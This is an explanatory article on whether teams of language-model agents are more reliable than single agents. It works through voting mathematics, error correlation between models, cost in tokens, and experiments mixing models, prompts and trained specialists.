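# Robustness of multi-agent language model systems: diversity, cross-checking and joint training

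## What a team of language-model agents is and what it means for it to be reliable

A multi-agent language model system is a group of AI agents that work on one task and combine their outputs or pass them to one another. By October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had built support for such groups into their products, according to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking firm Vals AI. Whether a group is more dependable than a single agent depends a good deal on how the agents connect and on what "dependable" means. People often assume that a group is more dependable because its members differ and can check each other.

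A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer questions and write code, but by itself it only takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with its own instructions, its own context and, often, tools such as a web search or a program that executes code. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop as observation, reasoning, action and reflection. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as a search. The software then adds the action and its result to a running history, which the model reads before it picks the next action. The history has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can look back on while it writes, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a "working memory".

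A team is two or more agents that do one task by combining their outputs or passing them between one another. An agent that rereads its own draft and corrects it is still one agent, on the definition that Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, adopt: everything happens in a single loop under a single running copy of the model. Two copies of the same model, each in its own loop with its own history, do make a team. (Many real teams are just that, copies of one model with different instructions.)

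### Why people build teams

The most obvious reason to use a team of agents is speed. If a job splits into five parts, five agents can do them at the same time. The research group Epoch AI describes a less obvious benefit in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). When one agent works through five subtasks in a row, it still has the text of the first four in its context during the fifth, and that text takes up memory and may confuse the model. If each subtask goes to a separate agent, every agent starts with a short history.

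Agents in a team can also have specialised roles. A long task may call for planning, searching, calculating and writing. Qi and colleagues argue that one agent struggles to do all of these, because the instructions for the different roles conflict and take up space in the same limited context. Splitting the roles gives each agent a narrower task.

For reliability, the most important reason to use a team is that agents can check each other's work. In *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for a feature of its programming tool, Anthropic advises users with a puzzling software fault to start several agents, give each a different theory, and have them try to disprove each other's. According to the documentation, a single agent tends to stop once it finds a plausible explanation. A theory that survives the other agents' attempts to disprove it should be more likely to be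 correct. This argument draws on how scientists work, and it assumes that the agents can detect each other's mistakes.

Dividing work among agents loses information. A single agent has its whole history in front of it at every step, while members of a team know only what reaches them in messages, which are nearly always shorter than the work behind them. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". Epoch AI likewise expects large gains only where a task breaks into parts that need little shared context. It believes that most economically relevant tasks are of that kind, but grants that the true share is an open problem.

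### Five ways to connect the agents

Suppose an investor wants to know why a company's profit fell last year although its sales rose. The public sources are an annual report, other filings with the regulator and some news coverage. Profit fell because the company wrote down the value of a business it had bought, and the charge appears only in a note deep in the annual report. Kim and colleagues distinguish five arrangements that could handle such a question.

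**A single agent** searches the news, opens the report, reads the notes and writes the answer. It communicates only with its tools, sending queries and getting documents back. Because there are no other agents, no information gets lost between agents, but no other agent looks at the answer either.

**Independent agents** each receive the question and work without any contact. Each sends only its finished answer to a final step that merges the answers. The merging method varies between designs. Kim and colleagues join the answers end to end without voting on or comparing them, so any gain must come from searching in parallel and not from correcting errors. Other designers use a vote. We may therefore learn little about one experiment from a finding about "independent agents" in another.

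**An orchestrator** is an agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results. Here it might ask one agent for the sales and profit figures, another for unusual charges in the notes, and a third for news of acquisitions. It sends each agent written instructions and gets back short reports, perhaps over several rounds. The agents under it have no links to each other. If the agent reading the notes finds the name of the troubled business, the agent searching the news will learn it only if the orchestrator notices that the name matters and passes it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason.

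**Agents that talk directly** work without a lead agent. Each agent sends its answer and reasons to all the others, reads theirs, and continues working, either for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. The number of pairs that exchange messages grows quickly, from three with three agents to forty-five with ten. In a variant that Anthropic describes, the agents instead post their findings to a shared document or database and read each other's findings there.

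**A hybrid** keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between the agents below it. Anthropic's Claude Code teams, an experimental feature that users must switch on, work roughly like this. A lead agent starts the others and puts tasks on a shared list. The others claim tasks from the list and can message each other by name. When one stops, the software sends its final answer to the lead. Each new member loads the project's standing instructions and reads a brief from the lead, but does not receive the lead's conversation with the user. So if our investor told the lead that she cares only about the European business, and the lead left that out of the briefs, the other agents would not know it.

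### Voting, debate and checking

The arrangement determines what each agent can send and to whom. Designers must separately decide what the team does when its members disagree and how it would notice that they are all wrong. They mostly rely on three procedures for this, alone or in combination.

In a majority vote, agents answer separately and the team reports the most common answer. If two agents blame the write-down and one blames rising wages, the team reports the write-down. A program must be able to tell which answers match, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter and harder for a page of explanation.

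In a debate, agents see each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The agent that blamed wages reads what the other two found in the notes and may change its mind, or it may talk them out of the right answer. This can happen because nothing in the procedure favours a correct answer over a persuasive wrong one.

A checker is an agent or program that accepts, rejects or criticises another agent's output. A simple program could check that the figures in the answer add up, and an agent could open the filing to see whether the note is there. In the loop that Anthropic describes, a rejected answer goes back with the objection to the agent that wrote it, until the checker accepts an answer or the loop reaches a set limit. The limit keeps the loop from running forever when the agent can't meet the objection.

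All of these help only to the extent that the agents make mistakes on different questions. If all three read the same mistaken news story, they will all vote for the same wrong answer. Error correlation is the degree to which agents make mistakes on the same questions.

### Tokens, and why teams spend more of them

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Models that reason before they answer also produce tokens that the user never sees. Compute is the amount of calculation a system performs. Because each token requires calculation, researchers usually measure compute in tokens or reasoning steps.

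Reading is where most of the tokens go. Each time an agent takes a step, the model receives its whole context again. Say the annual report runs to 60,000 words, or 80,000 tokens. An agent that takes ten steps with the report in its context reads 800,000 tokens. Three agents that each do the same read 2.4 million, before they have exchanged a single message. (If each of them needed only a third of the report, the total would drop back to about 800,000, so a team does not *have* to cost more. It depends on how cleanly the work divides.)

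Each round of discussion between agents adds more calls to the model. Kim and colleagues count up to *k* calls for one agent with a limit of *k* steps, *n* times *k* for *n* independent agents, and *n* times *k* per round for agents that use orchestration or debate. With ten steps, three agents and two rounds, that is roughly 10, 30 and 60 calls.

Vals AI had two models build 50 web applications, alone and in teams, and the teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. Most of the extra money went on re-sent context. In the most expensive setup, the agents under the lead read a median of 224 million re-sent tokens per application, against 55 million for an agent working alone. Vals AI ran each setup only once, on one kind of task, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but re-sending context raises the cost of teams in general. Epoch AI reports that Claude Research, Anthropic's multi-agent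 research assistant, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

A team that beats a single agent may do so because it used more compute rather than because its agents worked together. A single agent would often do better too if it could use four times as much compute. Researchers are therefore interested in comparisons at equal compute, in which the team and the single agent may use the same total.

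### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Average accuracy, the share of tasks that a system gets right, is the usual headline number, but it doesn't show whether the system fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two systems both score 80% on ten questions about company accounts. The first always answers the same eight correctly and always fails the other two, so users can learn which questions not to give it. The second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly every time, so users can't avoid its errors this way, and anyone who asks it the same question five times will get five correct answers only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

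*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure what the average leaves out. Its consistency score is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. The first system scores a perfect 1 and the second scores 0.36. A system that fails every task every time would also score 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

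Robustness is how well an agent performs when conditions get worse. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running the same tasks again under a disturbance and dividing the new accuracy by the old, capping the result at 1. They disturb the tools, which may time out or return garbled data; the format of the agent's environment, such as the order of columns in a table; and the wording of the request. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when a filings database malfunctions has a robustness of 0.75 to that fault. They do not cover deliberate attacks.

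A team's own members can also cause trouble. One agent may invent a fact, send a message to the wrong place or misuse a tool. Qi and colleagues describe how such a local error can spread from agent to agent until its origin is hard to find. In the accounts example, the agent that collects the figures might read thousands as millions, and the others might then notice the mistake or build on it. One could measure the effect of such errors as Rabanser and colleagues measure that of tool faults, by deliberately adding a faulty agent and seeing how far the team's accuracy drops.

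The terminology is not settled. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency over repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures cause). For teams, the relevant sense is how dependably a system gives correct results over repeated runs, under changed conditions and on the tasks it is given in use. A team can improve in one of these respects and get worse in another. For example, adding members may raise average accuracy but also create more points where errors can enter.

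Most teams so far consist of models that developers trained separately and then connected through written instructions. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that the developers of Claude Research had specified the agents' roles, and even how many agents to start, by hand in the prompts. It predicted that developers would replace such scripts with joint training, in which agents learn from the outcomes of tasks they do together. This raises two questions about the reliability of teams: whether differences and checks between agents reduce errors, and what happens when developers train the agents together.

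## Why voting helps and how shared errors limit it

A majority vote is the simplest way for a team to benefit from differences between its agents, because no agent has to recognise a mistake in another's work. The mathematical case for voting is older than computers and includes specific conditions on how different the voters have to be.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet analysed a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, as a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. He assumed that each member has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the members are independent, so whether one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as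 the group grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

Suppose five agents vote and each is independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three agents are. Three agents can be chosen from five in ten ways, so exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and all five with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. Adding these, the team is right 83.7% of the time. Eleven such agents reach 92% and twenty-one reach 97%. Each agent still errs 30% of the time, but the larger the team, the less often more than half of its agents err at once.

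By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

The size of the majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula we can compare real votes with: if the voters are independent, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). For our five agents, a 5–0 vote would be right 98.6% of the time and a 3–2 vote 70% of the time, no better than asking one agent.

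### Correlated votes and what they are worth

Real voters are seldom independent, even when they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes. For example, jurors who all heard the same dishonest witness will tend to make the same errors, even if they vote in secret. Agents' errors also have many common causes, since agents may share training text or retrieved documents and are often copies of one model.

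To see what this does to a vote, score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The share of correct votes is then the average of *N* scores. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of scores has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the error correlation. Adding up the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and dividing by *N*² gives

variance of the vote share = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.

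With *r* = 0 this shrinks towards zero as votes are added. With a positive *r* it never falls below *rp*(1 − *p*). We can also ask how many independent votes would have the same variance. That is the effective number of votes:

effective number of votes = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

A set of votes is never worth more than 1/*r* independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, the limit is ten, and a hundred votes are worth about nine. If *r* is 0.5, the limit is two. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove both formulas for repeated answers from a language model and trace them to survey statistics, where people from one household tend to answer alike. When some pairs are more correlated than others, the formulas still hold with the average correlation as *r*.

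Voting helps less when five agents are still right 70% of the time on average but tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.825 on 80% of questions, and with probability 0.2 on the other 20%, which are misleading. (The average is 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.70.) A majority of five gets 95.9% of the ordinary questions right and 5.8% of the misleading ones, or about 78% overall, against 83.7% for independent agents. As more agents vote, overall accuracy approaches 80%, because the majority gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

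The agents in this example do not influence each other, and their errors on any given question are independent. Across questions, their errors are correlated only because the agents find the same questions hard. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives this correlation as the variance of the success rate across questions, divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Here that is 0.0625/0.21, or about 0.30, which makes five votes equivalent to 2.3 independent ones. Adding more votes raises this number towards a limit of 3.4.

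### Why the correlation does not settle the accuracy

The effective number of votes doesn't determine the team's accuracy. In a different set of two-option questions, each agent is right with probability 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. The average accuracy is again 70%, and the correlation is again exactly the same, at 0.30. Yet voting barely improves accuracy with five agents and lowers it with many.

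| How often each agent is right | Error correlation | Five votes | Endless votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 82.5% on most questions, 20% on a fifth of them | 0.30 | 77.9% | 80% |
| 95% on half the questions, 45% on the other half | 0.30 | 70.3% | 50% |

The majority's accuracy depends on how many questions agents are more likely to get wrong than right, and an average over pairs of agents does not show this. Braha and de Aguiar's *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the general point to a 2010 paper by Kaniovski. Kaniovski showed that many different patterns of votes fit the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlations, and calculated the best and worst majority accuracy among them.

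The correlation does limit how much voting can change accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that, with two options, an unlimited number of votes can move accuracy away from the single agent's by at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). That limit is 29 points, up or down, in our examples with *r* = 0.30, and would be 4 points at *r* = 0.9. Voting will therefore achieve little when the correlation is high, but it isn't guaranteed to help when the correlation is low.

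*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that when questions have more than two possible answers, the result of a vote depends on which wrong answers match as well as on which voters are right. Two correct votes beat three wrong ones if the wrong ones all differ, but lose if the wrong ones are all the same.

### Copies of one model

Self-consistency is a common and inexpensive form of voting in which one model is asked the same question many times and the most common answer is taken. As the number of samples grows, the result settles on the answer the model gives most often. In the accounts example, suppose a model names the write-down, the correct cause, in 30% of its attempts, rising wages in 45%, and various other causes in the rest. A vote over a thousand attempts is then almost never right, even though a single attempt is right 30% of the time.

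Voting therefore removes occasional slips, such as a dropped digit in a sum the model usually gets right. When the model has a mistaken belief, most of its answers repeat the mistake, so the vote returns the wrong answer every time.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on 198 graduate-level science questions. He drew 64 answers to each question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. Both models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had an unusually large number of misleading questions, and a stronger model should have fewer. Even so, high agreement was a worryingly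 poor sign that an answer was correct. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the mechanism more directly, using teams of up to 30 copies of each of 13 downloadable models. Their terms come from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the group recognises it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates, so overestimates can cancel underestimates.

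On five sets of disjunctive questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, larger teams more often produced at least one correct answer, but the accuracy of their votes barely improved. For school-level maths problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 34.3% with one agent to 54.4% with thirty. Going from two agents to thirty raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on those problems, and by no more than 1.3 points on any of the five sets. Correlations between agents ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. At that average, thirty votes are worth about 1.3 independent votes.

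The two researchers also predicted the accuracy of the votes to within half a point on average, using the frequency of each answer to each question and assuming that copies are independent once the question is fixed. This is good evidence that the results can be explained by a model repeating its most frequent answer. They then raised one model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to make its answers more varied. The correlation fell and more teams contained a correct answer, but the vote was no more accurate, because the extra variety went into wrong answers.

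### How often different models make the same mistake

Copies of one model share everything, so they are a hard test for voting. Different models share less, though still a good deal.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It compares over 350 models, measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair,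 from Google and the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

Unlike the *r* in the formulas, this measures only whether two models choose the same wrong option when both fail, not how often both fail on the same question. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong options would tempt anyone. Still, when a team takes the most common answer, agreement on a wrong option can make the vote fail. Because this agreement rises with accuracy, better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to outvote.

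Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average *r* was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in Kohli's simulation of nine independent models with the same error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent models would almost never be unanimously wrong.

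Kohli also calculated the effective votes of human annotators on the same sentences and got 5.8. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a misconception shared by most people could not count as an error.

A vote can beat the typical member of a team and still lose to the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these errors had clear causes, as a few questions referred to a document that the models didn't have and others depended on court rulings from after their training.

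Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored nearly ten points above their average of about 0.75. It fell short of the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that scored below 0.6. The researchers also infer that the group collectively knows the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if fifteen agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure is very weak evidence of what the models know.

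*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta to decide how 1,189 bets on real events had turned out. The majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best model alone. Independent errors would have given the majority about 91%. The models' error correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so their three votes were worth about as much as 1.4 independent ones. Weak members cannot explain the small gain, because the models were about equally good.

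By the formula for majorities, three independent agents of this accuracy should be right about 99% of the time when all three agree and 82% of the time when they split 2–1. The actual figures were 88.3% and 57.8%. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign that a question was hard, but agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than the theorem suggests.

All three models read the same search results, so a gap in those results can mislead all of them. Kota gives the example of a question about whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the current season of *Saturday Night Live*. The search returned ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned him, and all three models answered no, but he did host. Their reasoning was sensible given the incomplete evidence. Separate searches might have lowered the correlation between their errors, but Kota kept the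 evidence identical to compare the models' reasoning.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Fifteen models, working in teams of two to thirty copies, gave 2.51 million answers to 529 of these problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varies between answers. For the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance, so thirty agents were equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents.

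Averaging thirty answers reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single agent. If the same answers had scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced error by 74% to 79%. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the answers share. Answers from different models were less correlated than answers from one model, but their correlation was still 0.59, which makes thirty of them equivalent to only 1.7 independent answers. An audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the questions, too few for faulty answer keys to explain these shared errors.

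These correlations vary a lot between pairs of models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates their effect on voting among agents that are each right 80% of the time. Even with unlimited votes, the error rate would still be 21% to 90% of a single agent's, depending on which pair of downloadable models from different families is taken as typical. The choice of which models to mix could therefore matter a good deal.

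### Where wrong answers scatter

Voting works best when there is one correct answer and the errors are spread over many wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets a long calculation right 30% of the time, and its errors are spread over dozens of other numbers, each given in no more than 5% of attempts. Most attempts are wrong, but the correct number still gets the most votes. Condorcet's condition that each voter be right more than half the time applies to choices between two options. With many possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

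Voting can substantially improve accuracy on school-level maths problems. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM, an early large model, solved 56.5% of a standard set when it answered once and 74.4% when it voted over 40 attempts. Bay and Yearick found a smaller gain on similar problems for Llama-3-8B, from 77% to 87%, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem.

They also analysed 256 attempts by a very small model at each of 500 competition problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most common answer was right on 45% of the problems. If the correct answer had needed more than half the votes, that figure would have been 20%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its wrong answers varied enough for the correct answer to be the most common.

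This seems to conflict with the finding that teams of thirty agents gained almost nothing on school maths. The difference probably lies in when the model reasons. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, which leaves little room for random error because copies of a model have the same first impression. When a model works through many steps before answering, it can make a mistake at any of them, and two attempts rarely go wrong at the same step. Two of their 13 models reasoned before answering regardless of the instructions. Those models' errors were less correlated, at 0.66 against 0.81 for the others, and thirty votes improved their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the accuracy of the rest changed by a point or less in either direction.

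Wrong answers don't always scatter, even when there are many to choose from. On the ten-option questions that Kim, Garg and colleagues studied, the models agreed on the same wrong option 42% of the time. A trick question or a missing document can lead every agent to the same wrong answer.

Voting can help a little even when the agents are not very different. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three versions of one model, each given different examples or context, classified speakers at council meetings. The versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The other two versions could outvote only the errors that neither of them shared, which were between 24% and 30% of each version's errors.

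Even on favourable tasks, the gains from voting end early. On the competition problems, Bay and Yearick found that the vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts. With 256 attempts, at least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, almost twice as many as the vote got right. More votes cannot close that gap, because on the remaining problems a wrong answer is more popular than the correct one. To pick out the correct answer, a team needs a way to judge answers other than counting how many agents gave each one.

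## Whether mixing different models, roles or prompts makes errors differ

When agents give a wrong answer more often than the correct one, adding votes from the same agents doesn't help, but adding votes from different agents might. Designers can make agents differ in four ways, each of which changes a different part of how an agent reaches its answer.

**Random sampling** changes only which words a model outputs. Two runs of the same model can make mistakes at different steps, but both draw on the same knowledge.

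**Prompts and roles** change what the model reads before it answers. In the accounts example, a designer could tell one agent to start with the notes in the annual report and another to start with the news, and the two may then find different evidence. But instructions can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

**Different underlying models** have different weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's output. Their developers chose different training text and methods, so one model may be right where another is wrong. Mixing models helps only to the extent that their training differed.

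**Separately trained weights** come from further training several copies of one model, each on different examples or for a different purpose. The copies can then differ in what they know, as different models do, but they all keep any of the original model's mistakes that the further training doesn't correct.

Experiments suggest that varying the prompts adds little beyond random sampling, while using different models adds a good deal more. Training agents separately can help most, but mainly because it makes each agent better.

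### Software in several versions

Engineers also hoped that programs written by different people would fail on different inputs. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers from two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

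Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screening test and were then tested on the million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

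Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios, and the mean fell from 387 failures for a single version to 131 for a trio. The drop is less impressive than it looks because one very bad program, which almost any two others can outvote, failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387.

Most of the failures that remained after voting came from one geometry check, in which the program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents made this mistake in all three languages and in several of the coding tools.

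Voting seems to have removed nearly every error except this one. Eighteen of the 48 versions failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and no trio failed more than 419 times. If all eighteen fail on the same 419 inputs, a trio fails there whenever it contains at least two of them, which is true of 5,406 trios. Those failures alone would average 131 per trio, the figure that Ron and colleagues measured. On this rough estimate, 38% of single versions make the error, and so do 31% of trios. A vote among all 48 versions should remove it, since most of them get the circle right.

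Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompts. One prompt was plain, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest by voting in groups of three and five. They then calculated how much voting would have improved results if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement it delivered.

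| What varied | Share of the gain when all three versions had the same one | Share when they were mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |

In each row, the other two factors could vary freely. Three programs from one model, even with different prompts and languages, achieved only about a quarter of the gain, and changing the prompt added almost nothing to teams that could already mix models. The chance of a fully correct program rose from 0.88 with a single version to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five.

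These shares probably make the models look more alike than they are. The independence calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, but if some inputs are harder, even unrelated programs will tend to fail on them together. This matters less when comparing the rows, since they all use the same calculation.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that failures that look different can have the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

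### Sampled, prompted and trained agents with three calls each

*Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison of the other sources of diversity. In its experiments, agents read short texts in nine languages and marked which of six emotions each text expressed. Every team made three calls to one model, and an emotion counted if at least two of the three agents marked it. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and wrongly marked emotions.

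In one team, the agents differed only by random sampling. In another, different prompts told them to look at surface cues, context or the structure of the text. For a third, the researchers trained three specialists, adding a small set of new weights to the model for each. Because training might help whether or not the agents differ, the researchers also tested a team that used one trained version three times.

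| Team of three | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 40.7 | 44.6 |
| Different prompts | 40.7 | 45.1 |
| One trained version, three samples | 50.0 | 49.1 |
| Three trained specialists | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Three trained specialists, less random sampling | 52.8 | 52.9 |

Using different prompts raised scores by half a point at most. Training raised them by 8 to 12 points, but the largest part of that gain came from training the model at all. Using three different specialists instead of three samples from one trained version added only 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. The best Llama specialist scored 53.5 on its own, slightly higher than the whole team.

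Prompts may have done so little because the models could barely read the hardest languages, which would make an instruction to pay attention to context of little use. The untrained Qwen teams marked no emotion on about 97% of texts in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, and on 86% of those in Zulu.

One could object that the majority vote wastes what the prompts contribute. When Shernazarov and colleagues took the most confident answer instead, the Qwen team with different prompts rose to 45.1, and they conclude that prompt diversity creates a usable signal. But the team with random sampling rose to 44.4 under the same rule, so the prompts themselves were worth about 0.7 points. (Roles might do more where agents respond to each other, as in a debate.)

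This evidence comes from one task and two fairly small models. A stronger model with several good methods available might respond more to being told which one to use.

### When a weaker but different agent helps

Mixing models makes errors differ more than mixing prompts does, but the models are rarely equally good. Adding a weaker model lowers the team's average quality, so mixing helps only if the greater difference in errors makes up for that loss.

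Suppose a strong model answers 100 two-option questions. It always gets the same 60 right and the same 10 wrong, and it has a 70% chance of getting each of the other 30 right, so its average score is 81. We take three copies of this model and replace one or two with weaker agents whose errors are unrelated and whose accuracy is the same on every question.

| Team | Average member | Majority vote |
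|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the strong model | 81 | 83.5 |
| Two copies and one agent that is right 75% of the time | 79 | 84.2 |
| One copy and two agents that are right 75% of the time | 77 | 86.6 |
| Two copies and one agent that is right 60% of the time | 74 | 82.3 |
| One copy and two agents that are right 60% of the time | 67 | 74.9 |

A single newcomer's vote matters only when the two copies disagree, which happens only on the 30 uncertain questions. The copy it replaced was right on 70% of those, so a newcomer that is right on 75% of them helps and one that is right on 60% hurts. The newcomer's accuracy on the other 70 questions makes no difference. Even if it correctly answers the ten that the strong model always gets wrong, the two copies outvote it.

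Two newcomers can outvote the remaining copy, so the possible gains and losses are larger. With 75% accuracy, they correct the answers to more than half of those ten questions. With 60% accuracy, they overturn nearly ten correct answers among the 60 questions that the strong model always gets right. The example makes mixing look better than it would be in practice, because the errors of real models are correlated.

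Unequal weights can help when combining models that differ widely in accuracy. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) combined answers from pairs of models in different proportions, using 767,520 answers to multiple-choice questions and a separate test on forensic tasks. Equal weights worked for models of similar accuracy that failed on different questions. Pairs with a wide gap in accuracy gained only when one of the two models had between a twelfth and a sixth of the total weight.

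### The mixture-of-agents dispute

The same trade is behind a dispute about teams that merge their answers in place of voting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had several models answer a request and then gave all the answers to another model, the aggregator, which wrote a new answer from them. The step can repeat in layers. With six freely downloadable models and three layers, their system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of the 57.5% of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. (This benchmark has a version of GPT-4 compare answers with reference answers, so it measures which answer a model prefers, and not whether the answer is correct.)

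Wang and colleagues credited part of the system's success to diversity. A two-layer version scored 61.3% with answers from six different models and 56.7% with six answers from one model.

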